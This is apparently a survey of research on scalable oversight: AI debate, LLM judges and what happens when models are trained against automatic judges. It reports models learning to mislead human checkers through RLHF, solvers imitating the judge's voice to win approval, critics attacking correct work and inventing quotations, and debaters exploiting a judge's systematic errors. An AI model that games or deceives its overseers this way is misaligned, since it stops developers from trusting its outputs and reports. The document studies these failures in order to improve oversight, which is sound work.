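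Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other's argument. Suppose two models debate whether a very large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. If the honest debater challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

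This is called the obfuscated-argument problem. The prime number is an easy case because the honest debater could explain the fast test to the judge, but other cases have no such shortcut. In earlier experiments, people defending wrong answers to physics questions could often build a long argument whose error an equally expert opponent could not find. To the judge, such an argument looks much like a long honest one, because in both cases almost every step the judge checks is correct, one side says the argument can be trusted, and the other says it must contain a mistake.

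Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent should estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of having to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument for the answer into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process for that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks one small claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

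If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for that one is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it also cannot find.

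An honest prover can still lose with a good argument, because the estimator can assign every part of it a small chance of being wrong. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could leave the conclusion with no support.

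Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's gains small on average, even if the argument is unstable. The procedure rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use estimates only for less exact subclaims.

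This only partly solves the problem. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem in July 2026 because the original definition of stability was faulty. They have not yet tested the procedure on language models.

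### Early results, with and without hidden text

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The debaters, but not the judge, could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo answered 48% of the questions correctly without help, about the same as guessing. It reached 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Human judges scored 60% without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. When GPT-4-Turbo could read the story, it scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy it lost by not seeing the story.

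More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This selection helped debaters defending right answers more than those defending wrong ones. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting the human judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy in debates. The judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence, they lost about a third of the questions, but accuracy on the rest was 94%.

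The judges in this experiment lacked information rather than ability, and the verified quotations gave them some of that information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks, including questions about mathematics, logic, science and images, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models each served as judge.

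Debate again beat consultancy on every kind of task. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, this advantage mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

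Kenton and colleagues also studied debates and consultancies in which the arguing model chooses its own side. In open consultancy, judges were as easily convinced by a consultant that chose the wrong answer as by one that chose the right answer. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. That trade-off is often worthwhile in oversight, but a judge that simply became more sceptical would show the same pattern.

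### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the task is to find the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared debate with open consultancy, so the proposer always defended an answer it had chosen.

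They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by nearly always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of false acceptances, and FN the number of false rejections. F1 for the verdict "incorrect" uses the same formula with the roles exchanged, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

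Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The last column of the table shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
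| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy.

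In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when given only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic could add little. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where debate worked, the critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail or an example grid that the proposed rule did not fit. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and false rejections hardly changed.

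A judge gains from a critic only if the critic is better than the judge, however much better the critic is at checking solutions than at producing them. All the critics were better at checking, including those in the two unsuccessful pairs, so this advantage alone does not make debate work.

With only five pairs of models, it is hard to know which condition matters more. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairs and both absent in the other two. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and they included both pairs that worked on the puzzles. An experiment that gave a careless judge an excellent critic would help separate the explanations.

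Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not match this benefit on the programming problems, so the improvement did not come simply from more computation. To judge finished answers, a developer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the later rounds.

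The judges in the successful pairs ended up about as accurate as their critics, within three points of macro-F1, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. The judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to give their own verdicts. The experiment therefore does not show how well the judges would resist a critic that tried to mislead them.

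### Factual disputes and prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

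In consultancy, a single adviser could both help and harm a judge's accuracy. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, but judges who started out right gave up their answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. Debate helped mainly by reducing this second effect. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

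Debate helped both groups, raising mainstream judges' scores to 71.1% and sceptics' to 69.0%. Mainstream judges scored 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics scored 5 points higher, a difference that could be chance. When judging debates, GPT-4o (69.8%) and the small model Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) scored about the same as people. GPT-4o's score rose to 78.5% when its instructions described a particular person's background and beliefs and the debaters knew them too.

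In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which most people have no settled opinion, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 produced the arguments, and the researchers collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy.

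The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028): 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterward. But a final accuracy of 57.6% in a group that small is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. Unlike the consultancy group, the debate group started well below 50%, so if some people were guessing, a second guess alone would have tended to raise its score.

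Carro and colleagues found that reading both sides' arguments did not consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be chance (p = 0.068), and it fell by about as much after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o changed by about three percentage points or less. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

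After the debates, the models other than Gemma were still far more accurate than the people. They probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures may reflect how the judges followed instructions more than what they believed, because they were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

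### Panels that vote or deliberate

A majority vote among judges can be more accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With seven such judges, this rises to about 71%. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. Voting also doesn't help if all the judges make the same errors.

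Carro and colleagues combined individual human judgments into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases are statistically significant, but they come from reanalysing the individual judgments, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

Discussing the debate did not reliably improve people's accuracy. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after members read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models, each arguing for one side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

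Discussion could make model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave two copies one belief and the third the opposite. Half the panels had a majority with the true belief, so accuracy would be around 50% if no judge changed its answer. Voting after the debate reached 53.8% accuracy, not significantly more than before it. When the panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels whose majority started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

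The discussions mostly produced conformity. When consensus was not required, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges whose belief was true changed their answer more often than those whose belief was false (26% against 18%), even though they had reported more confidence. Unlike debaters, who have to keep defending their answers, panel members can agree with each other.

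In panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models, while accuracy fell slightly when every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the gain may have come from those rather than from the mix of models. Enlarging the panels from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy in any arrangement.

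### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the results that use simple accuracy. For Khan and colleagues, the starting figure is the accuracy of judges who saw only the question. In the other studies, the same judges answered before and after seeing the arguments.

| Study and judge | Could the judge see what the debaters saw? | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | No, hidden story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
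| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | No, hidden story | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | No, debaters had sources | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Yes, but debaters knew more | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

Hidden information explains much of the difference. A judge who cannot see the story is unlikely to do worse by listening to the debaters, and a verified quotation can settle the question. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote, so a judge who did not know the facts had to decide which account sounded more plausible. Debate's success with hidden texts is therefore good evidence that it can bring out information, but weaker evidence that it helps judges follow reasoning that is too difficult for them.

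A judge's prior beliefs limit how much a debate can change. GPT-4-Turbo had no basis for judging a story it hadn't seen, but Claude Sonnet 4 already answered 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly, so changing most of its answers would have made them wrong. Results for people who start with false beliefs are also hard to compare with results for models told to hold them because, unlike a person, a model has to disobey an instruction to give up the belief.

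The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps, which would fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate failed both for the weakest judge and for a judge identical to the debaters. The human results fit less well, since the gap between people and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest in the study. None of these experiments varied the gap while holding everything else constant.

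In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well debate works as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. They rated models with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win. On questions about common misconceptions, judges improved as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. From trends like these, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the debaters were 400 Elo points ahead of the judge. In chess, the weaker player would be expected to score about 9% at that gap.

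The estimate for debate was far higher than those for three other forms of oversight, which ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. But a judge choosing at random between two debaters succeeds 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. So the estimate for debate implies very little useful oversight at that gap.

Whether a judge can check an objection depends on the task. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a fairly weak judge can work through that input, which is easier than writing the program. If a debater says that an airline accident in 2000 involved a test flight, a judge without sources cannot check the claim. This may be why Elasky and colleagues' better judges gained so much even though nothing was hidden from them. Experiments on research plans or policy advice, where some objections are easy to check and others are matters of judgment, would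 be more informative about the uses where developers most need help.

The results may also look better than they should because developers had trained the debaters to be honest. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both point out that this training may have made the models poor at arguing for wrong answers. If so, part of the advantage of defending the truth came from the training and would shrink with a model that had learned to deceive. The researchers also prompted these models to argue, whereas the original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's decisions.

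## What happens when writers and models are rewarded by an automatic judge

Using a judge's scores as a reward changes the texts the judge reads. Training debaters on a judge's decisions, as the original proposal intended, has this effect. Writers who benefit from a high score will produce more of whatever the judge approves, and these texts may be quite different from the ones used to measure the judge's error rates.

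Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 42% pass. Training then changes only the style of the wrong answers, until 80% of them pass. The judge now accepts 64 wrong answers and the same 18 right ones, so 82% pass.

| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
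|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 18 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 56 | 16 |
| Pass rate | 42% | 82% |
| Correct answers | 20% | 20% |
| Verdicts that are right | 74% | 34% |

A developer who saw only the pass rate would think the model had become almost twice as good. Retesting the judge on the original answers would not reveal the problem, because the judge has not changed and would still accept 30% of the wrong ones.

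A writer can produce this effect without understanding the judge. Suppose someone drafts five versions of a wrong answer and submits one that the judge accepts, if there is one. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being accepted, at least one will pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real drafts of the same answer tend to share the same flaw, so the actual chance would be lower. But reinforcement learning repeats this selection over thousands of attempts.

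In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured a similar effect in practice by training Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. The reward was a model's own verdicts, made without seeing the answer key. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, it must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong ones before training and at least 92% afterwards. Zhou argues that a judge that has seen a proposed answer rates how plausible it is, which leaves many plausible wrong answers for training to find. This judge was already very lenient before training, so a stricter one might resist the effect for longer.

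### Essay marking

Testing organisations met this problem long before language models could follow instructions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for American graduate schools, developed e-rater, a program that marks essays using measurable features of their language and organisation. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS told experts in writing and other fields how the program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers marked the same essays for comparison.

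The experts were better at getting undeservedly high scores from e-rater than undeservedly low ones. One essay that earned the top mark consisted largely of the same material repeated dozens of times. Powers and colleagues warned against using e-rater as the only marker in an important test.

These writers knew far more about e-rater than an ordinary student would, so the study is weak evidence of how often students would succeed. It is more relevant to models in training, which don't need the scoring system explained to them because they receive scores for a vast number of attempts.

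In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Several automatic markers, including e-rater, gave its essays high scores. The essays are a good test of validity because they contain no argument, so a high score can only have come from features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

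ETS replied that it did not rely on e-rater alone for GRE essays. A trained person also marked each one, and if the two scores differed by more than a set amount, a second person marked it too. So a nonsense essay that fooled the program would get more human attention. In a 2018 paper, ETS researchers Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor also described a filter they had developed to detect essays from Perelman's generator.

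The filter deals with a known kind of nonsense, but a new kind might need a new filter. The human marker is a more general safeguard, because anyone who reads a meaningless essay can see that something is wrong. That safeguard is weaker for long proofs and research plans, because a person may be no better than the program at recognising bad ones.

### Training for human approval

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training can make text more convincing to people too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually rewards a model according to a second model's prediction of what people will approve. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to check each computer program or answer to a question about a long passage.

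People approved more of the models' work after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. People with more time might have caught more errors, but a time limit is realistic for oversight.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to use training to make solutions easier to check. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in one role and incorrect solutions in the other. The researchers then retrained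 the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People with limited time also became better at judging solutions written in the helpful role, and worse at judging those written in the deceptive role. The model trained for legibility gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correct answers.

Unlike the judge in Zhou's experiment, this verifier kept learning from the solutions that had fooled it. This was possible only because the researchers knew the right answers. Without those answers, someone would have to work out which convincing solutions were wrong before the verifier could learn from them.

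### Rewards for individual steps

A judge can also provide more detailed rewards by assessing each step of a solution. Even a judge that applies a detailed rubric usually combines its findings into one score for the whole solution, and training then rewards or penalises every step equally. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, estimated how often this rewards wrong steps and penalises correct ones. In about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

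Their alternative has a judge match each rubric item to the step it concerns. Training compares that step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem, and adds the result to a separate reward for the final answer. A model trained this way averaged 72.5% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when the rubric produced a single score. For a larger model, the figures were 75.8% and 73.1%.

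Xie and colleagues also argue that whole-solution scores encourage reward hacking. The rubric gives credit for visible self-correction, so a model can raise its score by repeatedly checking and rewriting its work. On one competition, 48.1% of the solutions from the model trained with whole-solution scores got stuck in such loops or were otherwise repetitive, compared with 26.5% for the model trained with step scores.

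But the untrained model looped even more often, at 56.8%, so training with whole-solution scores did not increase looping overall. It did increase phrases announcing a correction, which rose from 0.9 per solution before training to 25.4 with whole-solution scores and 14.8 with step scores. Some of these corrections were probably useful, since both kinds of training greatly improved accuracy. The claim of reward hacking is plausible, but the looping rate is weak evidence for it.

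The evidence that the reasoning improved is also weak. Xie and colleagues report that the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% with whole-solution scores to 46.7% with step scores. The difference between 10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30 could easily be due to chance. Another LLM judge decided which steps were wrong. The paper calls this share the "faithful reasoning rate", but it doesn't measure whether the written steps produced the answer.

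Rewarding a model with step scores can also fail badly. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing each step's score with scores from other attempts, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model began writing each solution as a single step.

### Training against a critic

In debate, the opponent's objections might expose the errors that training would otherwise exploit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. The models debated questions about long texts and defended answers that the experimenters had assigned, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead a model to propose better answers.

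In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticised it. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer earned a reward if the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned one if the judge rejected it. For comparison, they trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with an answer key.

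The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In the longer form of debate, the weak judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. In the transcripts, the critic attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word.

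The proposer probably kept improving while its judge got worse because of how training used the rewards. For each problem, the model made eight attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still earn more than average, though the signal is noisier than before. This fits the argument of Elasky and colleagues that false rejections do less harm in training than false acceptances, although such a judge would still be useless for deciding which solutions to trust.

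Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran each set-up once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind had a different outcome. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder competition-style problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge supplies the reward. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder.

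Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but used it only to measure what was happening. They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example at the start of this section, it falls from 0.49 to 0.10 as training makes the wrong answers more convincing.

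With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, and MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and add remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitations. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

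With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the judge alone. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train for too long.

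This success depended on limiting the critic's messages to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues, like Wells and colleagues, think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the critic can't explain them fully within the limit.

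Even with the limit, the critic learned to attack correct solutions because that earned rewards, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic largely made up for the weaker judge.

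Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the solver this instruction, it obeyed at first, but its accuracy rose during training to a similar peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They describe this as a mild test. An aim that a model has acquired in training may be much harder to remove than one line in its prompt.

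In another trial, they used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth about each solution. The critic improved only slowly, although a version trained only to classify the solutions learned to do so accurately. The bottleneck therefore seems to have been the judge, which was hard to convince even when the critic was right.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found that a fixed critic worked about as well as one optimised alongside the solver. They selected the highest-scoring of many outputs instead of training the models, which can only bring out behaviour that a model already shows occasionally. A fixed critic may be enough against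 such behaviour but fail against tricks that a model learns over a long training run. Gould and colleagues also found that strong selection could overfit the judge, and that adding rounds of debate reduced this.

All these experiments used problems with definite answers and measured whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide on that basis too, so a solution with a right answer was supposed to win even if its argument was bad. Their solver still relied on mathematical shortcuts late in training. The results are good evidence that a critic can delay reward hacking, but they don't show that the model's arguments became more cogent.

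### Systematic errors

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warned that a debater might find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge. How much damage this does depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. A dishonest debater cannot plan around random errors, and asking the judge again will often correct them. But if a judge always makes the same mistake about a certain kind of claim, a debater can learn to steer the debate towards such claims.

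Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues examine this risk in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). A recursive debate narrows the dispute to one small claim, so a single wrong ruling by the judge can decide the outcome. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's team shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a judge must be reliable on every claim a debater could bring before it, not just on the average claim.

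A judge's average accuracy can mislead when a debater can choose which claims the judge rules on. Suppose a judge always makes the same mistakes, which favour the dishonest side on 5% of small claims, and the dishonest debater can end the debate on any one of 50 such claims. If the mistakes are scattered at random, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 50. A judge that is right 95% of the time could then decide most debates wrongly if the dishonest debater knew its weaknesses. This is close to a worst case, because the honest debater may also influence where the debate goes. But rewards from the judge would teach a debater which claims to choose.

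Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of diverse judges could reduce the risk. If three judges had the same error rate but made unrelated mistakes, the majority would misjudge only 0.7% of claims, and the chance of finding a misjudged claim among 50 would fall to about 30%. With 500 claims to choose from, that chance would rise to 97%.

Replacing the automatic judge with a person would not remove the problem, because people make systematic errors too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* describes debate as a shortcut through a huge tree of questions whose branches end in human judgments, because working through the whole tree would take too much work. Even a debate that worked perfectly would only give the same answer as the full tree, including the effects of any mistake that people consistently make.

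The existing experiments on juries do not test this kind of attack. Carro and colleagues tried panels of up to seven model judges, but had the debaters defend statements fixed in advance. They acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance, and do not show how well a panel would judge debaters that could choose their own claims.

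## Ways to improve judges and to correct for their errors

A judge comparing several answers to one question may apply different criteria to different pairs, rewarding detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether fixing the criteria beforehand helps. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. On a harder set, in which one model had written all six answers, even the most consistent of 13 judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the pairs. When a judge first wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, a reduction that would take a judge from conflicting verdicts on 40 of 100 pairs to about 34.

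This experiment measured consistency, which does not guarantee accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges also made fewer errors on questions with known answers, but they were comparing different models, so the result does not show that making one judge more consistent makes it more accurate. The judges also wrote the rubrics themselves, so a rubric could leave out whatever the judge that wrote it tends to overlook.

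Training a model specifically to judge had larger effects on consistency. Feng and colleagues compared six such judges with the general models they were trained from. Five of the judges produced 21% to 35% fewer conflicting verdicts on the harder set, and the sixth produced 10% more. However, the starting models were weak, and all six trained judges were less consistent than Qwen3-4B, a small general model.

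A trained judge may also do poorly on tasks unlike those it was trained for. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested five specialised models on criteria such as whether a text could damage a company's brand. Each did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model. Four were safety filters not designed for new criteria. The fifth was meant to accept custom criteria, but the yes-or-no format may have put it at a disadvantage. The judge that Kong and colleagues trained on expert analyses of proofs did better than GPT-5.5, but they tested it on other proofs, a task similar to its training.

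Asking a judge to check its own work did not help. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own verdicts and explanations and told them to correct any mistakes. Accuracy fell in nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, although the stronger models lost very little. One person labelled all 534 test items. The models were also old, and newer ones may be better at reviewing their own work. The result still fits the earlier finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge.

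Pairing a weak judge with a stronger one can greatly change the outcome. When Yang and colleagues had the small Qwen3-4B discuss its verdicts with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the first round and the last, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so using it without the discussion would have worked about as well. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the software counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A.

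### Reference answers and other evidence

A judge cannot notice that an answer contradicts a document it has not seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

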